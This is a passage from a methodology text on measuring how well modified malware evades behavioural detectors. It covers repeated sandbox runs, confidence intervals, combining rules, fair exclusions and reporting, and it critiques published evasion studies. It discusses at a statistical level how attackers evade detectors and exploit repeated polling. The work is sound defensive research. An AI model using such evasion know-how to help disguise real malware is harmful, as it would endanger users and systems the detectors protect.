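
If a sample takes ten times the resources of a run and $\rho$ is 0.6, this gives 2.6, or about three runs. At $\rho = 0.3$ it gives about five, and at $\rho = 0.9$ only one. If the tester also runs a control each time, $c_r$ should include it.

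The exact number is not critical. The table shows a tester's options for a budget equivalent to 1,500 runs, again with $\rho = 0.6$ and a success rate of 57%.

| Runs per sample | Samples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 125 | 4.0 points |
| 3 | 115 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 75 | 4.6 points |

One run per sample is nearly as precise as three, but it doesn't let the tester estimate $\rho$ or distinguish a detector that always misses the same samples from one that occasionally misses each sample. Five runs provide that information with almost no loss of precision. None of these designs removes bias, such as the bias from scoring an attack on the run it was fitted to.

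### How many runs for a claim about one sample?

Other samples provide little direct evidence about whether one particular file evades reliably. If that file evades detection in all five of its runs, the usual normal approximation gives a standard error of $\sqrt{1 \times 0/5} = 0$, as if the file were certain to evade every time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, criticise this method for small tests of language models and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. They consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary.

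When every run evades, the exact lower bound is easy to calculate. A file with evasion probability $p$ evades in all $n$ runs with probability $p^n$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The bound is 55% for five runs, 74% for ten and 86% for 20. To show that $p$ is at least 95%, the tester needs 59 evasions in 59 runs, or 92 in 93 if one run fails to evade. The same calculation applies to a file that the detector catches every time. After five detections in five runs, its evasion probability could still be as high as 45%.

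These bounds apply to a file the tester picked before seeing the results. In the earlier example, 36 of 100 samples evaded detection in all five runs. If a tester ran 100 files five times each, and each file's true evasion probability was 55%, about five of them would evade detection in all five runs by chance. A claim about a file picked because it evaded detection every time therefore needs new runs of that file.

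A statistical model can combine a file's own runs with the results for other samples. If the evasion probabilities follow a beta distribution with a mean of 57% and $\rho = 0.6$, a file that evades five times out of five has an expected evasion probability of 95%. This is much higher than the lower bound of 55% because most files in such a population either nearly always evade or nearly never do. The estimate is reliable only if the beta distribution fits well and the file is typical of the other samples.

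Ranking samples takes fewer runs than proving that one of them evades detection 95% of the time. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents five times in each of many configurations. In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished its task in some runs but not others. Among genuine attempts, $\rho$ was 0.46. They concluded that five runs were enough on average to distinguish between configurations, although the interval for any single configuration remained wide. A malware tester could use five runs to find the samples that deserve closer study.

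### What fuzzing researchers learned

Fuzzing finds software faults by feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs. Researchers compare fuzzing tools by running each one repeatedly on the same program, and a single run can rank the tools wrongly. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) found that one run of the tool AFL produced about 1,200 crashing inputs for a program, compared with about 800 for its rival AFLFast. Over 30 runs, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. Of the 32 papers they reviewed, 17 did not report their number of runs.

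Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, reviewed 150 later papers and found that 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. The papers that did use a test usually chose the Mann-Whitney test. With three runs per tool, it can never reach the standard 5% significance level, because the p-value is 10% even if every run of one tool beats every run of the other. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs.

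Other papers disagree about how much the number of runs matters. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that the ranking of tools changed when the number of runs rose from ten to 30, and advises researchers with limited resources to do more runs rather than longer ones. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) reports that cutting the number from 20 to five left its conclusions unchanged. Both results are plausible, since large differences between tools take fewer runs to detect. The advice to use ten runs applies to comparisons on one target program, which corresponds to one malware sample. A test with hundreds of malware samples can estimate an average across them with far fewer runs of each.

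### Comparing two attacks or two detectors

Two attacks should modify the same original samples, because some malware is easier to disguise than other malware whichever attack is used. The tester calculates the difference between the two success rates for each sample, then the average and standard error of those differences. If $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ are the observed rates for one sample,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p_A, \hat p_B).$$

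The covariance is positive if the same samples tend to be easy for both attacks. If each attack's average has a standard error of 4.1 points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 5.8 points when the attacks use separate sets of samples. If they share samples and their rates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 4.1 points.

To compare two attacks with one run per sample, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the samples on which the attacks' outcomes differ. Suppose that, of 100 samples, 20 evade detection only under attack A and 10 only under attack B. The test statistic is $(|20-10|-1)^2/30 = 2.7$, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so A's ten-point lead could be due to chance. With several runs per sample, the tester should use the cluster bootstrap, keeping each sample's runs under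 both attacks together when resampling.

Repeated runs help more in paired comparisons than in estimating a single average. Pairing removes much of the variation between samples, so random run-to-run variation makes up more of what remains. In Wang's comparisons of language models, this run-to-run variation was usually larger than the variation between questions. On one test of 164 programming questions, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison could detect between typical models was about 11 points. Pairing reduced this to about 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

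Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, with $k$ runs per sample for each attack, the tester needs about

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/k + \sigma_B^2/k\big)}{\delta^2}$$

samples. Here $\omega^2$ is the variance between samples of the true difference in evasion probability, while $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are now the run-to-run variances for the two attacks. If both attacks vary as in the 57% example, and their true evasion probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a ten-point difference takes about 270 samples with one run each, 167 with three runs, or 147 with five.

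A tester can compare two behavioural detectors even more precisely, because both can classify the same traces. The tester should use originals that both detectors flag, or a difference in attack success rate may only reflect which samples each one detected before the attack. The attacker also needs to fit a separate attack to each detector, or the targeted detector will probably look weaker than the other. Separate attacks produce different modified files, so the detectors can then share original samples but not traces.

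### When to stop

A tester who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will overstate the attack's success. Suppose a file evades detection in 30% of runs. The tester runs it once and stops if it evades; otherwise, they run it once more and average the two runs. The result is 100% with probability 30%, 50% with probability 21%, and 0% with probability 49%. The expected result is therefore 40.5%, although every run was genuine and the true rate is 30%.

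Adding samples until a comparison becomes significant causes a similar error. If two attacks are equally effective, a single test at the 5% level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If the tester checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%, and with ten checks it rises to about 19%.

It is simplest to fix the number of samples and runs in advance, using a small pilot to estimate $\rho$. A tester who wants to be able to stop early can plan the checks in advance and apply a stricter threshold at each one. With five checks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5%. Stopping because the sandbox time has run out causes no bias if the verdicts did not influence how quickly the tester used that time.

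## Does running a sample several times make a detector harder to evade?

If a modified sample evades a behavioural detector in only some runs, a defender can run the sample several times and combine the verdicts. The number of runs and the combining rule then become part of the detector. Extra runs give benign programs more chances to trigger a false alarm, so a fair test compares the multi-run and single-run detectors at the same false positive rate (FPR).

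### Rules for combining verdicts

The simplest rule flags a file if the detector flags any of its runs. If the false positive rate is 1% per run, a benign program has a 4.9% chance ($1 - 0.99^5$) of at least one alarm over five independent runs. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the defender has to raise the threshold until the rate per run is about 0.2% ($1 - 0.99^{1/5}$). The detector then catches less malware in each run, which cancels part of the gain from running the sample several times.

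A majority rule flags a file if the detector flags at least three of five runs. If the detector flags 1% of benign runs, this rule would flag about one benign program in 100,000. The defender can therefore lower the threshold until the detector flags 10.6% of benign runs and still flag only 1% of benign programs.

If the detector gives scores, the defender can also compare the average or highest score across runs with a threshold. Using the highest score is the same as the any-run rule, because the highest score exceeds the threshold exactly when at least one score does.

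The table shows how much modified malware each rule would catch if a single run caught 43%. It assumes that scores for benign programs and malware follow bell curves with the same spread, and that each rule's threshold is set so that 1% of benign programs trigger an alarm after all their runs.

| Rule | Independent runs | Intraclass correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 43% | 43% |
| Any of five runs, or highest score | 74% | 53% |
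| Majority of five runs | 95% | 59% |
| Average of five scores | 99% | 61% |

Averaging does best here because the scores differ only by random noise, which tends to cancel out. The any-run rule is better for malware that does nothing in most runs. Suppose a payload works in 20% of runs, and the detector flags only those runs. Over five runs, the any-run rule catches this malware 67% of the time and the majority rule 6%. Averaging could also miss it, since four low scores can hide a very high one.

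### Correlated runs and whole-sample thresholds

Runs of the same sample tend to resemble each other, so repeating them improves detection less, and adds fewer false alarms, than if the runs were independent. If the same 1% of benign programs trigger an alarm in every run, the any-run rule flags 1% of benign programs over five runs, compared with 4.9% if the runs were independent. If the correlation between runs is 0.6 and the chance of an alarm varies across programs according to a beta distribution, the rule flags about 2%.

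The benefit shrinks in the same way. In the earlier example of 100 modified samples, 57% of runs evaded detection, and 36 samples evaded it in all five of their runs. With the threshold unchanged, the any-run rule would catch the other 64 samples, compared with about 94 if the runs were independent. The majority rule would catch only 42, about the same as a single run.

A defender therefore can't calculate the overall FPR from the per-run rate. The defender has to run each benign program as many times as the service will run each file, combine the verdicts, and set the threshold by the share of programs flagged. The defender then has to check the result on separate benign programs. Running 1,000 of these programs five times each gives only 1,000 combined verdicts. At a true FPR of 1%, the expected number of false alarms is ten, but the actual number could easily be five or 15.

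A detector can also be trained on each sample's traces as a group. Researchers commonly copy a sample's label onto its idle traces, a practice that Kaya and colleagues also question. This does less harm if the detector receives several traces together, because only some of them need to contain malicious activity. Training for consistent verdicts, described earlier, also uses several traces but still lets the detector judge one run at a time.

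### Variation as a sign of malware

Differences between runs can be evidence of malware. Kasama, Yoshioka and colleagues (2012), in *Malware Detection Method by Catching Their Random Behavior in Multiple Executions*, proposed flagging programs that behave differently when run again in the same sandbox. They reasoned that malware often picks random file names or server addresses to avoid detection, while benign software has no need to.

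Kasama's later thesis describes how the system ran each program for 60 seconds on a real Windows XP machine connected to a simulated internet. The system listed the files the program created, the entries it added to run itself at start-up, and the hosts it contacted, ignoring order, duplicates and temporary files. If two runs gave the same list, or one list contained all of the other, the system classified the program as benign. Otherwise, it classified the program as malicious. This rule meant that a run stopping early would not by itself raise an alarm.

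With two runs, the system caught 69.6% of 5,697 malware samples and flagged 1.6% of 819 benign programs. (One table in the thesis gives 67.8% for the malware.) When Kasama increased the number of runs and flagged a program if any pair differed, the results barely changed:

| Runs per program | Malware flagged | Benign programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.6% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 70.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 71.3% | 2.0% |

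Most malware that used random names evidently did so every time, so a second run was enough to reveal it.

These rates may not apply to current software. Over a third of the malware belonged to one old family, Virut. Kasama also loaded each benign program as a single file, without any other files it needed, so some may have done very little. Including temporary files raised the FPR to about 17%, so the method depends heavily on which differences it ignores. Benign programs also vary from run to run, though less than malware by many measures in the endpoint data from Avllazagaj and colleagues. An attacker could avoid this detection by making malware behave the same way every time, though Kasama argues that this would make the malware easier to analyse.

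### Repeating one environment or using several

Running a file again in the same sandbox mostly produces small differences. In *Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution for Multipath Malware Tracing*, Botacin ran 21,000 Windows malware samples ten times each. The samples came from infected users' computers between 2012 and 2020. About 62% took more than one path through their code, but only 1% of those contacted different IP addresses and 3% looked up different domain names. No later run revealed a different malicious goal.

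Running a sample again can still produce a result when the first run fails. In *Evaluating Malware Forensics Tools* (2022), researchers ran 4,800 malware files three times each, and 3,380, 3,554 and 3,632 files ran successfully in the three rounds. If failures had been independent, about 1,890 files would have succeeded all three times. At least 2,803 did, so many of the failures must have involved the same files each time. A retry would therefore help less often than it would if failures were independent.

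Changing the environment reveals more of a sample's behavior than simply rerunning it. When Botacin altered the system's responses to each sample, the average number of paths with distinct network addresses or similar evidence rose from one after ten ordinary runs to 2.4 after 300 altered runs. Forcing samples down every branch of their code gave 7.6 after 1,024 runs, though some forced paths may be impossible on a real machine.

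In *PFUZZER*, Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni tested a system that changes what a sample can detect about its machine from run to run, and builds on the changes that produce new behaviour. From 315,231 malware samples collected between 2018 and 2023, they selected 1,078 that seemed sensitive to their environment. Each sample had ten minutes of sandbox time, with up to 55 seconds per run. Many runs ended early, so the system typically completed more than 40 runs per sample.

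PFuzzer revealed new suspicious activity in 457 samples (42%), including 146 that had shown none in an unaltered run. Whenever the researchers found something new, they repeated the unaltered run for eight minutes to check that the first had not been too short. They didn't compare PFuzzer with dozens of unaltered runs, so the 42% includes anything that repetition alone would have revealed. Botacin's results suggest that repetition would have revealed little. The percentage would be lower for ordinary malware, because the researchers had chosen samples likely to respond to PFuzzer's changes.

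Bottura and colleagues compared PFuzzer with BluePill, which runs a sample once and gives preset answers to known environment checks. Of 895 samples, PFuzzer found more activity than BluePill in 323 and less in 14. They also compared PFuzzer with Enviral, which changes the environment over repeated runs but can't return to an earlier setting and try another direction. PFuzzer found more activity than Enviral in 393 samples and less in 22.

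Gorter, Giuffrida and van der Kouwe (2023) reported in *Enviral* that their system, Enviral, exposed 39% more hidden activity on average than BluePill, a similar system. Bottura and colleagues later found that Enviral did worse than BluePill. They attribute the earlier result to a mistake in modifying BluePill, running it for too little time, and using a crude measure of activity. Each team was testing its own system, so an independent comparison would be useful.

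Seeing more of a sample's behaviour does not necessarily change a detector's verdict. Bottura and colleagues gave CAPE, a free sandbox that also examines files and memory, the 146 samples that had shown no suspicious activity in an unaltered run. CAPE classified 68% of them as malware, so altered environments could have corrected its verdict on at most the other 32%. The PFuzzer experiment provides no false positive rate, which matters because benign programs may do unusual things in altered environments too.

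### Sandbox services and endpoint products

A sandbox service can run a file several times before a user opens it. An endpoint product, however, has to judge the run in progress, because ransomware may encrypt the user's files before a second run can begin. Kasama also considered multi-run detection suitable for online services but too slow for real-time protection on a user's computer.

Once an endpoint product flags a file on one computer, its maker can still block the same file everywhere. Suppose the detector catches a modified file in 43% of runs, and users on different computers open the file one after another. If the runs are independent, the file gets past the detector on an average of 1.3 computers before the first alarm. Blocking the file after that alarm protects only later users. If the attacker sends every victim a file with a different hash, the maker can't use one file's hash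 to block the others.

The any-run rule also produces too many false alarms for popular software. At an FPR of 0.01% per run, a benign program on 10,000 computers has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The detector's maker would do better to judge a file by the share of computers on which it is flagged, with different thresholds for rare and common files.

### Detectors that answer at random

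Some detectors can give different verdicts on exactly the same input. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (Karbab, 2026) presents MAGMA, a static detector that compares a file's code with known malicious and benign code. Five copies of a language model then vote on whether the file is malicious, with randomness added to their answers so that they can disagree. MAGMA sends the file to a human analyst if the vote is too close, which by default means a 3–2 split but not a 4–1 split.

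MAGMA's accuracy rose from 96.4% with one vote to 97.6% with three and 98.4% with five. Using seven or ten votes didn't improve it significantly, presumably because copies of the same model make many of the same mistakes when given the same evidence. With five votes, the false positive rate was 1.6%, and 4.2% of files went to an analyst.

An evaluator should treat the whole poll as the detector and repeat it several times on each file. The five votes in a poll produce one verdict, so they count as one test. Suppose each copy independently votes "malicious" 60% of the time for a modified file, and 3–2 splits either way go to an analyst. MAGMA would flag the file in 34% of polls, pass it in 9% and refer it in 58%, but a single poll would show only one of these outcomes. The evaluator should average each rate over files and report the three separately, since a referral is neither a detection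 nor a successful evasion.

If a behavioural detector can also give different answers for the same trace, the evaluator needs to run each file several times and query the detector several times on each trace. The evaluator then averages the results over queries, then runs, then files. Repeated queries on one trace measure the detector's randomness, but they don't show how the malware would behave in another run.

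The chance of evasion also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If an attacker could submit the file above ten times and get a new poll each time, the chance of at least one pass would rise from 9% to 60%. A service can prevent this for identical files by reusing its first verdict. An evaluation should state how many attempts the attacker had and whether each one triggered a new poll.

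### Testing against an attacker who knows the rule

A modification designed to evade one run is a weak test of a detector that combines the results of five. The test attacker should know the number of runs, the rule for combining their results and the range of environments, and should design the modification for several of the sample's possible behaviours. Once the modification is final, the tester does a complete new set of runs and records one combined verdict per file. The single-run detector needs the same test, with an attack designed for it and the same false positive rate per program.

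The results of Digregorio and colleagues suggest how much such preparation could matter. The earlier calculation for their single-trace attack showed that an any-run rule over five runs, with the threshold unchanged, would have missed 6–57% of the files, depending on how similar the runs were. Their attack fitted to several traces evaded detection in 74.7% of new runs with the same 20% limit on added calls, which raises the range to 23–75%. That attack allowed for variation between runs but did not target a combining rule, so an attacker who knew the rule might do better.

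The tester also has to define success differently for a sandbox service. On an endpoint, an evasion succeeds only if the detector misses the same run in which the malware does its harm. A sandbox service gives its verdict before the malware does harm on a user's computer. Malware that stays idle in all five sandbox runs and then works on the user's computer has therefore succeeded, even though no sandbox run both evaded detection and did harm. The tester needs separate runs on realistic machines to check that the files cleared by the service still work.

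No published study appears to have tested a multi-run malware detector in this way. Lindorfer and colleagues came close when they discussed how an attacker might defeat DISARM, their system for comparing behaviour across sandboxes. An attacker who knew the scoring formula could try to manipulate the distances it uses. They argued that adding a lot of random behaviour would make malware less reliable and more conspicuous, but they did not test this. In Karbab's threat model, the attacker knows MAGMA's general design and can see its verdicts, but has no access to its prompts, model weights or database of code. A stricter test would give the attacker these too.

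### Are the extra runs worth the cost?

The first few repeats bring most of the benefit. In the bell-curve example with a correlation of 0.6, averaging the scores raises the detection rate from 43% with one run to 53% with two, 61% with five and 64% with ten. Unlimited runs in the same environment would raise it to only 67%. Using different environments could raise that limit if it makes the runs less alike, but each environment has to be set up and maintained.

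An ordinary sandbox run takes about five minutes, according to Botacin. Five runs take 25 minutes on one machine or five minutes on five machines, using the same total amount of computing. VirusTotal's feed received about a million new files a day in the data described earlier. Running each file once would keep about 3,500 machines busy around the clock, and running each five times would take about 17,400.

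Shorter runs can reduce the time needed to run a sample repeatedly, but they may miss behaviour. When Bottura and colleagues cut PFuzzer's runs from 55 to 30 seconds within the same ten-minute limit, it found less activity in 35% of the 457 samples. When they extended the runs to 80 seconds instead, it found less activity in 31% of samples because fewer runs fitted into the limit. The right length depends partly on the monitoring software. Maffia and colleagues ran each sample for five minutes because their monitoring slowed programs to the point where five minutes was equivalent to about two minutes and 20 seconds of normal running.

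Polling language models is also slow. MAGMA took about 42 seconds per file, while two conventional neural networks each took less than a second and were 94.2% and 97.2% accurate on the same files.

A service can save resources by rerunning only files with borderline scores. If 5% of files get four extra runs, the average is 1.2 runs per file. The service has to set its threshold for the whole procedure, including the decision to rerun. But a modified file that scores very low in its first run would never get a second one, so the adaptive test has to include attacks that aim for such a score.

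## What should an evaluation run and report?

The same runs can yield very different attack success rates (ASRs), depending on which samples the tester keeps and what counts as a success. The tester therefore has to decide both before seeing the attack's results, and publish enough detail for readers to check those decisions.

### The procedure

These steps are for a behavioural detector. A static detector normally needs only one scan per file, so repeated runs are useful only for checking whether the malware still works.

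1. Write down the claim, the unit it counts and the main measure. For example: "Among malware that this version of the detector flags at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), the attack raises the average share of runs that are working evasions."
2. Choose environments that fit the claim. A result from one sandbox covers only that sandbox, and a test in several should give a separate result for each. Set the detector's threshold on benign programs in the same environments.
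3. Decide how to recognise each sample's payload, for example by checking whether planted files end up encrypted.
4. Run every original several times. These selection runs show which samples the detector flags and which carry out their payload. The test attacker can also use the traces, because none of these runs will count towards the result.
5. Apply a definition of "detected" chosen in advance, such as "flagged in at least three of five selection runs".
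6. Generate the modified files, then make no further changes to them. If the attack can't produce a file for a sample, record that as an outcome.
7. Run the originals and the modified files in rounds. In each round, every file runs once, in random order and from a clean snapshot. If the test has to stop early, all the files will have had nearly the same number of runs.
8. Record the verdict and the payload result for each run. Repeat a run only if the sandbox itself failed, and decide this without looking at the verdict or at which version was running. If the malware crashes, that is a result and the run stays in.
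9. Calculate each measure for every sample, then average over the samples. Confidence intervals have to keep all the runs of a sample together.

Step 5 applies separately to every detector in the test. In *PhantomCall*, the researchers scanned 5,029 modified files with four antivirus engines. Three commercial engines missed 14% to 18% of the files, and ClamAV, a free engine, missed 74%. The researchers had selected the original files because other detectors flagged them, but they report no results from scanning those originals with the four engines. ClamAV may have missed some of the files even before they were modified.

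### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 malware samples, one sandbox, and time for five selection runs of each original and five final runs of each version. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to the samples during the test.

| | Original files | Modified files |
|---|---|---|
| Samples collected | 200 | – |
| Flagged in fewer than three of five selection runs | 20 removed | – |
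| Payload never seen in the selection runs | 30 removed | – |
| Attack produced no file | – | 10 failed attacks |
| Samples in the final runs | 140 | 140 |
| Final runs | 700 | 700 |
| Runs with a "benign" verdict | 84 (12%) | 350 (50%) |
| Samples with a "benign" verdict in at least one run | 56 (40%) | 98 (70%) |
| Samples with a "benign" verdict in all five runs | 2 (1%) | 40 (29%) |
| Runs in which the payload worked | 560 (80%) | 490 (70%) |
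| Working evasions | 14 (2%) | 210 (30%) |

The main result is that the share of runs in which the sample evaded detection and its payload worked rose from 2% to 30% after modification, with a 95% interval for the second figure of about 24% to 36%. Counting all evasions, whether or not the payload worked, the average rate is 50%, compared with 12% for the control. The payload didn't work in 140 of the 350 runs that evaded detection. The modification seems to have damaged some files, since the payload worked in 80% of runs before it and 70% after. Someone who wanted a high number could report that 70% of the modified samples evaded the detector, but 40% of the unmodified ones did too by the same rule.

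The ten samples for which the attack produced no file belong in the denominator, because the attacker tried and failed. Counting each as five failed runs lowers the rate of working evasions from 30% to 28% (210 of 750 runs).

The 20 samples that the detector rarely flagged don't count towards the ASR. The tester should still report them, because a defender needs to know that a tenth of the collection often goes undetected even without an attack.

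The whole test takes 2,400 runs, of which 1,000 are selection runs. At five minutes per run, ten machines would finish in 20 hours.

### Which exclusions are fair?

Testers can fairly leave out a sample for a reason that concerns only the original file, if they set the rule in advance and report how many samples it removed. The claim then covers only the kind of malware that remains. Leaving out a sample because its modified version failed is unfair. Suppose an attack breaks 40 of 100 files, and 54 of the other 60 evade detection. The ASR is 54% if the broken files count as failures, but 90% if the tester drops them.

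It can be hard to tell from a paper which kind of exclusion took place. In *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*, Ebrahimi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested an attack that appends bytes to the end of a malware file. They compared VirusTotal behaviour reports from before and after modification and excluded the non-functional samples, which made up more than 90% of the original dataset. About 6,000 samples remained, so the original dataset must have had more than 60,000.

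Their description doesn't make clear whether the excluded originals never ran properly in VirusTotal's sandboxes or the modification broke them. In the first case, the exclusion was reasonable, and the results describe the small share of malware that did run. In the second, the excluded samples were failed attacks, and including them would lower the average evasion rate against one detector, MalConv, from 73% to about 7%. The first explanation is more likely, since Windows doesn't execute the appended bytes and they rarely interfere with a program. But they should have stated the reason, because they excluded nine tenths of the data.

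The study's denominators are also unclear in other places. Ebrahimi and colleagues define the evasion rate as the number of modified files that evade detection and still work, divided by the number of samples given to the attack. They give the total as 6,037 in one place and 6,307, which is the sum of the categories, in another. The dataset includes 659 viruses, but the evasion rates in an experiment on viruses imply a total of 926. The rate for rootkits against MalConv is 69.23%, which is impossible with the 53 rootkits listed, because 36 successes would give 67.9% and 37 would give 69.8%. A count beside each percentage would have exposed these discrepancies.

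### Filters for inactive malware

Researchers often remove samples that do very little in the sandbox. This is reasonable when the aim is to study how a modification affects active malware, because if a program never does anything, researchers can't tell whether it still works after the change. But the results then provide little evidence about malware that stays idle in a sandbox and attacks elsewhere.

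Digregorio and colleagues started with 5,474 files. After filtering, which included their 15-call minimum, they had about 160 left for the single-trace attack with a 20% limit on added calls. They don't report how many files they lost at each stage, so readers can't tell how many were too inactive, how many the detector missed and how many the attack couldn't handle.

In one setting of the functionality test in *PhantomCall*, all 559 samples evaded detection, but only 211 met the requirement of 20 calls in both original runs. This requirement is fair because it depends only on the original runs.

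Even so, a rule like this can make an attack look more damaging than it is, because only the originals have to qualify, and an undamaged modified version can fall short by chance. Running the selected originals again as controls would show how often they also fall short.

*PhantomCall* describes its earlier exclusions in more detail than most studies. The researchers started with 20,456 samples and ended with between 559 and 3,662 for each setting. They removed files that were too large for the detector or their analysis tools, files they couldn't parse, and packed files, whose real code is compressed or encrypted until the program runs. The high success rates therefore apply to unpacked malware. This limit is sensible because the attack has to find calls within a program's code, but malware authors do pack their files.

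An activity filter can also change the mix of malware families. Andam and colleagues excluded the near-empty traces described earlier, which left 2,516 of their 8,047 programs and only 26% of the malware. Among remote-control malware, the filter kept 87% of njRAT samples, 67% of XWorm, 37% of AsyncRAT and 28% of DCRat. Vidar's share of the malware rose from 1% to 3.4%, and Phorpiex disappeared. A tester who wants an average for the original mix can weight each remaining family by its original share, but weighting can't account for families that the filter removed completely.

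Changing the detector can also change which samples qualify. *PhantomCall* retrained MalConv to resist the paper's attack and compared the old and new versions only on the 1,123 samples that both flagged. The ASR fell from 99.9% to 81.0%. Using the same samples makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out any ordinary malware that the retrained version no longer detects, so the tester should also report how many samples were missed this way.

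### Bounds for the missing samples

A tester can show how much the exclusions might matter by counting the excluded samples first as failures and then as successes. Let $e$ be the share of detected samples that the tester excluded, and $r$ the success rate among the rest. The rate $R$ for all the detected samples must satisfy

$$(1-e)\,r \;\le\; R \;\le\; (1-e)\,r + e.$$

In the worked example, the detector flagged 180 samples, and the tester excluded 30 because their payload never appeared. So $e$ is 16.7%, and $r$ is 28% with the ten failed attacks included. The rate of working evasions for all 180 samples is between 23%, if the 30 excluded samples would never have succeeded, and 40%, if they would have succeeded in every run.

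The gap between the bounds always equals $e$, so a test that excludes most of its samples leaves a wide range of possible rates for the full collection. In the *PhantomCall* setting with 211 eligible samples, 182 passed the functionality test, which gives the published rate of 86%. For all 559 evading samples, the rate could be anywhere from 33% to 95%. The detector built by Andam and colleagues caught 98% of the malware in its test set. Even if it caught 98% of all the malware that passed the filter, its detection rate for everything they submitted could be anywhere from 26% to 99.5%.

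These extremes are unlikely, and the tester can narrow the range by picking some of the excluded samples at random and running them on a physical machine or a better-prepared sandbox. If the tester reruns 12 of the 30 inactive samples in the example and ten still do nothing, most of the group is probably broken or obsolete. If ten of them start working, the sandbox is the problem and the main result should be interpreted with more caution.

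The bounds apply only to samples with unknown outcomes, and the attack's known failures count as failures in both calculations. The bounds don't account for chance, so the tester should also report a confidence interval.

### What others need to repeat the test

A report should include the following details, either in the text or in a published file:

- the detector's version and threshold, and its FPR on benign programs in the same sandbox;
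- the type of virtual machine, the operating system's version and language, the user's privileges, the installed software and any security features that the tester turned off;
- the time limit for each run and the rule for ending a run early;
- the network access, which could be none, simulated replies, recorded replies or a live connection;
- the script for simulated user actions;
- the date each sample first appeared and the start time of every run;
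- the random seeds for choosing samples, searching for modifications and ordering the runs;
- the result of each run.

A paper can report some of these details in one sentence. Andam and colleagues report that they used Windows 10 with live internet access, turned off Microsoft Defender and Windows Update, installed an older version of the .NET framework that some families needed, and restored a clean snapshot before each run. Digregorio and colleagues give the version of their virtual machine software. *PhantomCall* gives the versions of three of its four antivirus engines and the date the researchers installed all four, 24 April 2026. The date matters because the engines' signatures change constantly.

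Network access is the hardest setting to reproduce because a live server may be gone when someone repeats the test. Testers can replay saved server replies instead, as in the Kinsing test by Udeshi and colleagues, but the malware may not behave exactly as it did in the live run. Reusing a random seed reproduces the tester's own choices, such as the order of the runs, but can't make the malware behave the same way again.

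The results file should have one row per run, with the sample's hash, the version (original or modified), the start time, the detector's score and verdict, the payload result, the number of recorded calls and any sandbox error. A reader could use it to recalculate every rate in the worked example, try a stricter definition of "detected", or check whether evasions cluster in a few families or on one day. The tester can publish this file without the modified malware, and can share the malware privately with researchers who have a safe place to run it.

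### A test with 300 runs

A small team can still run a useful test if it keeps the control runs and makes a narrower claim. It could take 60 samples from about ten families whose payloads it already knows how to recognise, and run each original once to see which ones the detector flags. It would then pick 40 of the flagged samples, at random if there are more, and run the original and modified versions three times each. This takes 300 runs in total, or about 25 hours on one machine at five minutes per run.

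If half the runs evade detection and runs of the same sample are as similar as in the earlier examples, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish an attack that works half the time from a control rate of 10%, but too large to rank two attacks with similar success rates. Three runs of a file are also too few to show that it evades reliably. With only one selection run, the chosen samples will include some that the detector catches only occasionally, and the control runs will measure how much this matters.

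A team with a tight budget can reasonably drop the second sandbox, the comparison between several attacks and the longer runs. It should keep the controls and continue recording the payload, because without them it can't tell a successful attack from a sample that often does nothing.

Scanning a file with a static detector takes little compute, so the team can use nearly all its runs to test functionality. It could scan hundreds of modified files, randomly choose 50 of those that evade detection, and run the original and modified versions of each three times.

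### Existing guidelines and how often researchers follow them

Most of these recommendations have precedents in general guidance for security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes ten common pitfalls and finds them widespread, even in papers at leading conferences. Several apply directly to robustness tests:

- sampling bias, which careless exclusions can cause;
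- data snooping, such as scoring an attack on the trace that the attacker used to design it;
- inappropriate baselines, such as having no control runs;
- neglect of base rates, which makes a high FPR look harmless;
- evaluation only in a laboratory;
- an unrealistic threat model, such as an attacker who doesn't know how the detector combines several runs.

An older set of guidelines, by Rossow and colleagues (2012), deals specifically with malware experiments. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) summarises their main requirements as building the dataset and handling benign programs correctly, and reporting openly what the researchers ran. It recommends reading both sets of guidelines before designing an experiment, and adds that a test of a model under attack needs an adversary who adapts to the defence.

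Alrawi and colleagues give the most detailed advice on sandboxes. They recommend testing a sandbox on malware with known behaviour, comparing a carefully prepared environment with a default one, and collecting evidence from at least two monitoring tools. They suggest starting with two-minute runs but also trying other lengths. They also ask researchers to isolate the sandbox from real systems, limit its network traffic and get approval from their institution.

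Neither the ten pitfalls nor the sandbox guidelines treat variation between identical runs as a separate problem. Alrawi and colleagues list the number of runs among the settings a researcher has to choose, but don't recommend a number or explain how to combine the results.

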